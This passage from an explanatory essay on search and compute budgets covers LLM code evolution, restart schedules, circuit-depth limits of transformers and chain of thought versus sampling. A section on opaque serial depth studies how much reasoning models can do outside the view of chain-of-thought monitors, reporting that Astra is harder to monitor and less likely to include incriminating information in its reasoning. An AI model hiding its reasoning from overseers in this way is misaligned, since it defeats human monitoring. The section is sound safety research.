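| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.4% |
| Scheduling a language-model service | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. It was the only task on which evolution won by more than 5% with the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of improvements, on which editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

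They call evolution's usual margin an accounting artefact, but its average advantage was 9% at equal proposals and still 7% at equal tokens, which suggests that token counting explains only part of it. On most tasks, sampling had almost stopped improving, so six times as many attempts changed little. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might favour it more.

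Removing faulty programs made a much larger difference. One evolutionary method had seemed to beat sampling fivefold at scheduling transactions, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300, and the scorer accepted it. Once such programs were removed, the method's advantage was 2%.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four problems. A simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences may be luck. On the sphere problem, none of the three methods got above 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's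 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

A middle course is to sample many edits in each round and carry forward only the best program. This is the simple evolutionary algorithm again, with a language model making the copies. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested it with 64 and 512 edits per round, keeping the total number of edits the same. The method beat repeated edits of the starting program on circle packing and on a problem about overlapping functions, but not on a third problem, about sets of integers. Its best circle packing, a record among published methods, took 14 rounds of 512 edits. On the overlap problem, the version with 512 edits per round was among the best methods, even though it used an eighth as many rounds as the version with 64. Adding an archive of earlier programs, or rules to keep the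 programs diverse, didn't help.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that always editing the best program starts well but soon stops improving. The size of the rounds may explain the difference, because choosing the best of 512 edits makes the search less likely to commit early to a poor line of improvement.

### Why independent sampling does so well

Many of the sampled programs contain a search of their own. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, a typical program is a search method that runs for up to 1,000 seconds and tries to improve a given construction. A program for packing circles can adjust their positions step by step. Independent sampling removes feedback between programs, but each program can still use feedback thousands of times while it runs. Beck and colleagues found that raising each program's time limit from 5 to 20 seconds gave a particularly large improvement. *What Do Evolutionary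 Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that on mathematical problems, automatically tuning the numbers in a single intermediate program often matched the final result of the evolutionary run.

A problem's formulation can also limit every method equally. On one of Gideoni and colleagues' problems, where lower scores are better, all their methods reached 0.3521. When the researchers changed the formulation to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt matter too. ShinkaEvolve found the same strong circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one run without them.

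Showing a model its earlier work can make it explore less. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models often repeat an earlier answer almost unchanged when they can see it. Evolutionary runs also repeat earlier work. In the runs that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examines, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines the search had already deleted, and most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

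The best balance between long runs and many runs varies widely. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved's group tested evolutionary methods on the task of scheduling a language-model service. With about 800 proposals in total, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals and another with 36 runs of 22.

Feedback between programs still helps when a first attempt is likely to need repair. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods on ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two of them, while the simple sequential method did so in six.

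## Anytime algorithms, restarts and lucky runs

A searcher with a fixed budget can use it for one long run or divide it among several short ones. The better choice depends on how quickly a run's answers improve and how much runs differ.

A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and get the best answer it has found so far. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term in 1988. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) gives examples such as real-time diagnosis and the control of mobile robots, where finding the best possible answer would take too long or cost too much. An anytime algorithm's performance profile plots answer quality against running time.

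To choose between one run of length *T* and *k* runs of length *T*/*k*, compare two curves plotted against run length. One shows the average quality of a single run, and the other shows the average quality of the best of *k* runs. The long run is better on average if the first curve at *T* is higher than the second at *T*/*k*. Suppose a one-hour run scores 50, 60 or 70 with equal probability. The average is 60, but the best of four such runs averages about 68. A single four-hour run is therefore better only if the three extra hours raise its average by more than about 8 points. This assumes that the searcher can tell which of the four answers is best.

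Some algorithms must be given the deadline before they start, and Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein called these contract algorithms. The baker's Fibonacci plan is one, since she has to fix the number of loaves in advance. A user can turn a contract algorithm into an anytime one by running it with deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and so on. If the user has to stop just before the eight-minute run ends, almost 15 minutes have passed and the user has the answer from the four-minute run. Getting the same answer therefore takes at most about four times as long as it would have if the user had known the deadline.

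Ordinary A* isn't an anytime algorithm, because it has no route to return until it has found the best one. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) describes a simple change that makes it one. The program multiplies the estimated distance remaining by a weight greater than 1, so it favours towns that seem close to the goal. It usually finds a route sooner, though not always the shortest, and then keeps looking for better ones. If its best route so far is 120 km long and the lowest unweighted total on the open list is 100 km, no route can be shorter than 100 km, so the current one is at most 20% too long. The change helps most when a decent route is easy to find but proving that a route is the shortest takes much longer.

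### Runs of unpredictable length

Many search programs make random choices, so two runs on the same problem can take very different times. If only one run needs to succeed and every run takes exactly 100 seconds, ten parallel runs finish no sooner than one and do ten times the work.

If running times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 seconds, the first of ten parallel runs finishes after 10 seconds on average. The ten runs together then use 100 processor-seconds, as much as a single run would use alone. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so a run that has already lasted a minute still needs 100 more seconds on average, the same as a new one, and restarting it saves no time.

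When very long runs are more common than this, a new run is more likely to finish soon than one that has already been going for a while. Suppose a run takes either 1 second or 1,000 seconds, with equal chance.

| Policy | Average time | Average processor-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One run, never abandoned | 500.5 seconds | 500.5 |
| Ten parallel runs, stopped at the first success | 1.98 seconds | 19.8 |
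| One run at a time, restarted after each second | 2 seconds | 2 |

Ten parallel runs do well because the chance that all of them are slow is only 1 in 1,024. But they use ten processor-seconds even when one run would have been enough, and they occasionally take 1,000 seconds. Changing the number of processors doesn't help much, since even the most efficient number, 13, uses 14.6 processor-seconds on average. Parallel search beats a single sequential run that never restarts, but a sequential policy that abandons slow runs and restarts beats both.

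Hogg and Williams (1994), in *Expected Gains from Parallelizing Constraint Solving*, found a real case much like this one. Their program tried to colour the 100 points of a graph with three colours so that no two linked points matched. In 10,000 runs on one of their two graphs, it took 15,122 steps on average, but many runs were far shorter. Ten parallel runs were 76 times faster than one, using about 2,000 steps in total across all ten. Restarting a single run after every 412 steps needed about 410 steps on average.

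On the other graph, every run took between about 50,000 and 65,000 steps. Ten parallel runs were only 1.1 times faster than one, so they did about nine times as much work. No restart policy helped. Most of the hard graphs in the wider experiment also gained little from independent parallel runs.

### When to give up

If the searcher knows the distribution of running times, the best policy is to restart after the same time *t* whenever a run fails. A failed run gives her no information about the next one, so the best limit for the first run is also the best for every later run. If *X* is the running time, the average cost is

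E[min(*X*, *t*)] / P(*X* ≤ *t*),

which is the average time spent per run divided by the chance that a run succeeds. In the example, a limit of 1 second gives 1/0.5 = 2 seconds.

Someone running a program usually doesn't know the distribution of its running time. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) shows that doubling the time limit after each failure can then be arbitrarily slower than the best policy. The paper considers a program that finishes after one second with 1% probability and otherwise runs forever. Restarting every second takes 100 seconds on average. With doubling, the average time is infinite, because each new limit is twice as long as the last but only 1% less likely to be needed. Running copies in parallel without restarts is also unreliable, since 64 copies all fail more than half the time.

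In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a universal schedule that works for any distribution. Its limits, in seconds, begin

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

Each time the schedule has completed two runs of the same length, it adds one of twice that length. The first 15 runs include eight of 1 second, four of 2, two of 4 and one of 8, so each length gets 8 seconds in total. The schedule therefore spends a fair share of its time on runs of about the best length, whatever that is. Its average running time exceeds the best policy's by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the best policy's average running time, and no universal schedule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the 1-or-1,000-second example, it takes about 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2 for a searcher who knows the distribution.

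*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that the schedule can still be worse than never restarting. If every run takes exactly 1,000 seconds, the schedule spends 10,240 seconds on shorter runs before it allows a run long enough to finish. A newer policy avoids most of this loss. Its average total time is at most a constant times the geometric mean of the original algorithm's running time, which never exceeds the ordinary mean.

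### Heavy tails in practice

A backtracking program builds a solution one choice at a time and undoes its latest choice when it reaches a contradiction. After a bad early choice, the program may have to try an exponential number of later choices before it reconsiders the early one. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) added randomness to such programs and ran them thousands of times on the same problems. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs needed at most 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't finished after a million.

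Running times like these have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a run lasting longer than *x* falls only as a power of *x*:

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *C* · *x*^(−α), with α below 2.

If α is 0.5, runs that last 100 times as long are only ten times rarer. If α is at most 1, the average run length is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated values between 0.10 and 0.67 for the problems they analysed. A real backtracking search must end eventually, so its average run length is finite, but the sample average keeps jumping as rare, very long runs are added.

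They then tried different restart limits on a problem about moving packages by truck and plane.

| Restart after | Runs that succeed | Average backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 backtracks | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 backtracks | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 backtracks | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 backtracks | 32% | 307,550 |

Raising the limit from 16 to 250 doubles the chance of success, but each failure uses about 16 times as much work. With a good limit, the program solved the problem in 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original version without randomness. It also solved a circuit-design problem in 165 seconds that the original hadn't solved in 24 hours. These times don't include the many trial runs needed to find a good limit. Gomes and colleagues also tried the universal schedule but found it was often too slow in practice.

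Restarts helped much less when the tail wasn't heavy. On a block-stacking problem, they cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails for problems with no solution, where every run has to rule out all the possibilities, so none can get lucky. They also found none with local search, which starts with a complete guess and repeatedly changes parts of it. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports that even well-chosen restart times made one local search program only about 1.4 times faster on average. Wörz and Lorenz prove that restarts help whenever running times have a long tail.

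Restarts can also improve a parallel search. Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled tested this in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), using programs that plan a robot's movements by exploring at random, for example through a narrow gap in a wall. On tasks that parallel copies always completed without restarts, restarting them made the search four to eight times faster. On some harder tasks, copies without restarts never finished within 3,000 seconds, while most of the restarted searches did. In a maze where running times varied little, restarts gave no advantage. Pausing runs and resuming them later, which should save work, didn't reliably help because the paused programs slowed the computer down.

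### Speed-ups greater than the number of processors

In the 1-or-1,000-second example, ten parallel runs are about 253 times faster than one committed run. Speed-ups greater than the number of processors also occur in depth-first search, which follows one branch of a tree to its end before trying the next.

Suppose a tree has two halves with 1,000 leaves each. One half contains many solutions, and searching it finds one after about 100 leaves. The other half contains none, and the program has no information about which is which. A single processor working from left to right needs about 100 leaves if the good half comes first and 1,100 if it comes second, or 600 on average. With one processor in each half, the search always ends after about 100 steps. Two processors are therefore six times faster on average, and they examine only about 200 leaves in total. If there were just one solution,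 equally likely to be anywhere in the tree, the ratio of average times would be almost exactly two. Experiments on sliding-tile puzzles in the 1980s supported a model of this kind, in which clustered solutions give average speed-ups greater than the number of processors.

Grama, Gupta and colleagues, in *Search Algorithms for Discrete Optimization Problems*, give a simple upper limit on speed-up:

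*p* × *W*/*W*p,

where *W* is the work of the sequential search and *W*p is the work of the parallel one. A speed-up above *p* therefore means that the parallel search did less work. Its search overhead is negative, because it visits the candidates in a luckier order.

The dominance argument still holds, because it concerns the best sequential policy and these comparisons use a worse one. A single processor can alternate between the two halves of the tree and find a solution after about 200 leaves. It can also cycle through the ten runs that each take either 1 or 1,000 seconds, giving each run one second at a time. This takes about 11.7 processor-seconds on average, compared with 19.8 for the parallel version, because the single processor can stop before it has started all ten runs.

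Parallel search can also be unlucky. If the first branch contains the solution, the other processors do unnecessary work. Adding processors can even slow a search down by changing which parts it explores first. *Consistent Linear Speedups to a First Solution in Parallel State-Space Search* shows that giving branches fixed priorities makes speed-ups consistently proportional to the number of processors.

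### Fixed time budgets today

*Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues, 2025) in effect measured performance profiles with two inputs, time and the number of parallel attempts. Networks trained for 17 difficult tasks, such as coordinating warehouse robots, had up to 300 seconds and between 4 and 256 parallel attempts on each new problem. One method sampled attempts independently, while another used the results of each batch to adjust the network's weights before the next batch.

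With 30 seconds and 64 parallel attempts, independent sampling did better than adjusting the weights. With 300 seconds on the eight hardest tasks, adjusting the weights clearly won, but only with at least 64 parallel attempts. Each adjustment takes time that could have gone into more attempts, and small batches make the adjustments unreliable. A third method did best on almost every task by taking less time to use feedback. It prepared a family of varied strategies in advance, then used each batch of results to choose which to try next. The time budget doesn't include the extra training for that family.

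Researchers have recently made similar comparisons with language-model agents, which write code, run it and respond to the results for hours at a time. On the engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), the better of two shorter runs, chosen in hindsight, never beat one longer run and scored 3.4 points lower on average. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with two or four shorter ones on tasks that involved speeding up the software that runs AI models. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On single operations, which are smaller tasks, the best of four short runs did slightly better. OpenAI's Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, but Anthropic's Claude did so on only three.

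Longer runs stop being worth the extra time once the performance profile flattens. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave agents six hours in total for machine-learning problems and varied how long each run could last. Single runs kept improving with longer limits, but raising the limit beyond three hours hardly improved the best result from the whole six hours. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found no sign that longer runs gave better results on open research problems, whether it compared different agents on the same problem or one agent's runs on different problems. But it didn't test giving the same agent more time on the same problem.

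Measuring compute in tokens instead of hours favours short runs, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a session of 100 steps processes about 5 million tokens. Four sessions of 50 steps process about the same number but give the agent 200 steps in total. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that agents at first improve faster than independent sampling but fall behind it as sessions get longer, so several short sessions can beat one long one. A long history can also make an agent perform worse or stop too soon.

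Agents do not always behave like anytime algorithms. On an aircraft design task in OWE-Bench, some agents kept working after finding their best design and submitted a worse one. Changing the stated time limit also changed how Claude Opus 5.5 worked. With a four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour.

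## How many serial steps different networks can take

A trained network could run a sequential search internally, but each round needs the result of the previous one. Twenty rounds therefore take at least 20 dependent steps, and probably several times as many, because in each round the network has to choose candidates, evaluate them and compare the results. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer network could fit 20 rounds into one forward pass. That is enough to find a number between 1 and a million by repeatedly halving the range, and far more than the two rounds needed to find a valley on a map, but too few for a chess search of 1,000 simulations that each depend on the last. A wider network can evaluate more candidates in each round, but width doesn't increase the number of rounds it can run.

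### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists study this limit using Boolean circuits, which turn input bits into output bits through simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. The depth stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0 because majority gates can count many inputs at once.

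In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Each layer consists of sums, products and simple functions, which a circuit can compute in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also has constant depth.

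The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow, and doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length can track a changing state, such as the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles. It can also tell whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can do either for inputs of every length.

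The cups need so few layers because two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle. A network can combine 1,000 shuffles in pairs to get 500, then combine those in pairs, and so on. After ten rounds it has a single shuffle that gives the final order.

### The circuit value problem

Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output bit of a Boolean circuit, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate after the gates that feed into it.

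Combining steps in pairs doesn't work here. A shuffle of five cups is a list of five positions, so it's easy to combine two shuffles into one. But if a circuit passes 100 bits from each level to the next, those bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. A table of what several levels do to every state would be far too large to write down.

The circuit value problem is also P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a program can quickly convert any of them into a circuit value problem. A fast parallel method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, which nearly all complexity theorists think is impossible.

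Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with a depth polynomial in the logarithm of the input length. Theorists believe the circuit value problem is inherently serial. Tracking the cups is not, although a fixed-depth transformer probably can't do it. As a rule of thumb, Liu and colleagues suggest that a problem is likely to be inherently serial if its natural solution is a long chain of dependent steps, but tracking the cups is an exception.

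### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine-learning problems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues apply it to reasoning, decision-making and the modelling of physical systems. Colliding billiard balls, for instance, can emulate any computer, so predicting where they end up is in general as serial as running the computer. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems in which even approximately optimal behaviour requires inherently serial computation.

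They compare several kinds of model:

| Model | Can run in parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one forward pass | Yes | No |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers) | Yes | No |
| Linear state-space model (carries a memory forward by linear updates) | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Network with repeated layers | No | Yes |
| Transformer with chain of thought | No | Yes |
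| Diffusion model built on a TC0 network | Not by known methods | No |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the model can take enough steps. The model also needs enough memory, and a recurrent network with a small fixed memory couldn't store the open list of a large A* search.

The experimental evidence is less clear than the theory. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid in which a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096. This suggests that depth is useful, but both networks have constant depth, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

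As with Rule 110, these results apply to the worst case, and a parallel method may find a good enough approximation. For example, a game-playing program can look ten moves ahead and estimate the rest, which greatly reduces the number of serial steps.

For problems beyond P, the total amount of work is the bottleneck. Checks of 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers to a puzzle can run in parallel because none depends on another, but no computer could finish them all. Many problems that people solve by search, including Sudoku on ever larger grids, are probably of this kind. A longer serial chain helps with them only if feedback greatly reduces the number of candidates to check.

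### How far each design can go

Suppose each network in the table has 60 layers. The first three read 1,000 tokens, the diffusion model revises its draft 48 times, and the last two take 1,000 reasoning steps.

| Design | What it feeds back | Longest chain, in layers | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Looped transformer, four loops | Hidden states, after each loop | 240 | 240 |
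| Recurrent network | Memory, from each token to the next | 1,059 | 1,059 |
| Text diffusion | Draft tokens and vectors | 2,880 | 60 or 2,880 |
| Chain of thought | One token at a time | 60,000 | 60 |
| Latent reasoning | One hidden vector at a time | 60,000 | 60,000 |

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) says that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but names no study. Looping by itself reduces the number of weights, not the amount of arithmetic, since running 60 layers four times takes as many operations as running 240 similar layers once. If the number of loops is fixed, the model remains in TC0.

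In a chain of thought, the output of the last layer can influence the first layer only through the written token. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Latent reasoning removes this limit by feeding a hidden vector, often thousands of numbers long, directly back into the network. Meta's COCONUT (2024) is an early example.

A text diffusion model starts with a canvas of random tokens and repeatedly revises all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC0, then under certain conditions even infinitely many revisions don't take the model beyond TC0. As the number of steps grows, the output approaches a fixed target, so later steps hardly change it. In one study they cite, a language model did about equally well with 32 steps and with 1,024. The theorem assumes that the complexity of the output doesn't grow. A text diffusion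 model can still build a longer chain by finishing one canvas, adding it to the prompt and starting another.

### Opaque serial depth

Developers can check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but they can't read the computation within a forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much serial computation a model can do unread. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable intermediate outputs.

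One measure of how many serial steps a network takes is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. It is used instead of the number of layers because designers disagree about what a layer is. The size limit rules out a giant table of every possible input and output, which would be shallow but useless as a measure. Multiplying two numbers adds 1 to the depth, and adding up *n* numbers in pairs adds log₂ *n*, rounded up. A layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function of depth 1 therefore has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

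Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published figures for serial depth are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth, because its attention layers need only one more step to add up twice as many numbers.

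The bounds depend on how a program breaks down each operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, and concluded that such models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. But in later figures for Gemma 4, the bound is 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger ordinary one.

They also depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from an intermediate output, or whether training optimised it to resemble human writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. An output counts as readable only if:

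- the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or other human-readable material;
- virtually all its possible values are tokens whose meanings come from that training;
- nobody has changed the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, such as encoded hidden states.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is then roughly

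*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. If *L* is 60, *d* is 4,096 and *S* is 131,072, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

Sheffield and colleagues find that opaque depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years, and that it does not exceed 17,000 in any open model with a readable chain of thought. Developers have lengthened the written reasoning instead. If our 60-layer model fed its hidden vectors back into itself for 1,000 steps, its opaque depth would be nearly 5 million.

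Developers can calculate this depth before they train a model, but it doesn't show whether the model's chain of thought will be honest or even understandable. If later training garbles the chain of thought, the calculated depth stays the same.

### DiffusionGemma

The opaque serial depth of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on what counts as readable. Between revisions, the model passes on a canvas of draft tokens and a vector for each position. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's depth twice, under different assumptions about what is readable, and compared it with that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on.

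| Model | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last row assumes 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, so the typical figure is about a third as high.

The vectors are mixtures of the model's token representations, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. Engels and colleagues cut each mixture down to its eight most likely tokens, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither change lowered scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final text at that position or nearby.

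This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. It also suggests that the model makes little use of the vectors for long hidden reasoning, although its design would allow it. But Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could change how a future model uses them. Even if every draft is readable, the reasoning can be hard to follow because any token can change at any step. Sheffield and colleagues' rule excludes mixtures of tokens, so the higher figure seems to apply under that rule.

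### OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's next model would reveal less of its thinking because of a new technique. According to Kahn, the technique was looping, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote in a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate the models' actual depth from this. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times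 as deep as those models.

The statement rules out a change on the scale of latent reasoning, but a modest increase in depth could still matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

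Another reason monitoring is becoming less reliable, according to Pachocki (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that using a larger model can have the same effect. Depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything, but a better-trained model may do more with each step.

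### Why parallel networks won

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. The whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can work on every position at once. For a document of 4,096 tokens, a transformer makes 4,096 predictions in one pass through 60 layers, which run one after another.

A recurrent network must process the first token before it can finish the second. The same document takes a chain of 60 + 4,096 − 1 = 4,155 layers, about 69 times as long, even if the total arithmetic is the same. Training then has to work back through the whole chain to adjust the weights.

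Graphics processors need many operations to do at once, and training a recurrent network on more documents at a time would supply them. But batches larger than the critical batch size waste examples, and in the training runs that Merrill and colleagues studied, that size was about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens. At that size, each layer of a transformer can process about 17 million tokens at once, compared with 4,096 for a layer of a recurrent network.

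A network that can process a whole text in a few parallel steps can't also perform a long serial computation in the same pass. Linear state-space models, for example, carry a memory forward, but their updates are simple enough to combine in parallel, which is why they remain in TC0.

Chain of thought lets transformers take many serial steps while largely keeping the speed of parallel training. The model trains on existing text in parallel, then writes its own text one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, it has to write its reasoning before that reasoning can be scored, but the weight update can still process all the written tokens in parallel.

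### What would bring recurrence back

Looping lengthens the chain of serial steps but, unlike older kinds of recurrence, still lets the network process every position at once. Four loops through 60 layers make 240 serial steps, however long the document is. Besides Astra, Raschka mentions Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with repeated layers.

Full latent reasoning is much harder to train. When a 60-layer model reasons for 1,000 steps in text, training can process all the steps in parallel, so only 60 layers have to run in order. If each step depends on a hidden vector from the one before, 60,000 layers have to run in order, and then again in reverse to compute the gradients. The gain in performance would have to justify the slower training, or someone would have to find a way to shorten the chain.

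Researchers are still trying to build networks that can take more serial steps. Sheffield and colleagues single out the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, which can pass hidden states forward throughout a long text. They calculate that even fairly small models of this kind would have far greater opaque depth than any open model that reasons in text. Those models are hypothetical, so the calculation shows what the design allows but doesn't predict how well it would perform.

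Faster serial hardware would also help. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay from 2024, considers what would happen if the best training methods became highly serial. If one company had a chip that completed each step 50 times faster than its rivals' chips, a training run that took it six months would take them 25 years, however many graphics processors they added. The essay suggests large single chips, such as those made by Cerebras, but puts the chance that training shifts this way below 25%.

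Developers also have reasons besides speed to accept or reject hidden reasoning. Kahn notes that hidden reasoning makes a model harder for competitors to copy by training on its outputs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the first reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, has called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

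## One long chain of thought or many samples

A user who has 32,000 tokens for a hard question can have a language model write one chain of thought of that length, or make eight independent attempts of 4,000 tokens each and combine them. If the final answers are short, such as numbers, she can take the most common one, which is called majority voting. If she has a scorer, such as a set of tests for a program, she can take the highest-scoring attempt, which is called best-of-N.

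Sequential methods also come in two kinds. The model can write a single longer chain of thought, or it can refine a finished answer by rereading it and trying to improve it, perhaps several times. Parallel samples use feedback too, since each token in a sample depends on the tokens before it, but no sample depends on the others.

### A problem that short chains cannot solve

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem on which one long chain of thought can replace an enormous number of short ones. The model receives a list of links between points, in random order and with random labels, and three marked points: *s*, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The links connect *s* to exactly one of the other two, and the model has to identify which one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

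In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths of length *L*, and the marked points are at the ends. Mirtaheri and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of queries, each of which names a point and returns its neighbours. Following the path from *s* takes at most *L* − 1 queries. But with (*L* − 2)/2 queries or fewer, every strategy is right exactly half the time. If each path has 100 links, 99 queries are enough to solve the problem, while 49 are no better than guessing.

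To see why, imagine the paths side by side, with the links in each numbered from 1 to 100. A query reveals at most two links, so 49 queries leave at least two positions where the searcher has seen neither path's link. If the paths crossed over at one of these positions, the right answer would be reversed, but everything she has seen would be the same. Both versions are equally likely, so she can only guess, and a majority vote over many such chains does no better than chance.

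These chains fail partly because they are too short to cross a path from end to end. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore also study "bridge" graphs, where a chain can fail even when it is longer than the shortest route. Suppose the route from *s* has 400 stages, and each stage offers a short way of 10 links and a long way of 20. The searcher can query only points she has already reached and can't tell which way is shorter until she has tried it. The shortest route has 4,000 links, but choosing at random at each stage gives a route of about 6,000.

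Their theorem implies that, on this graph, a chain of 4,800 queries beats guessing by at most about six in a million. A majority vote would need more than a billion of these chains to be right two-thirds of the time, while a single chain of 9,600 queries is right more than 99.9% of the time. In general, the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of stages.

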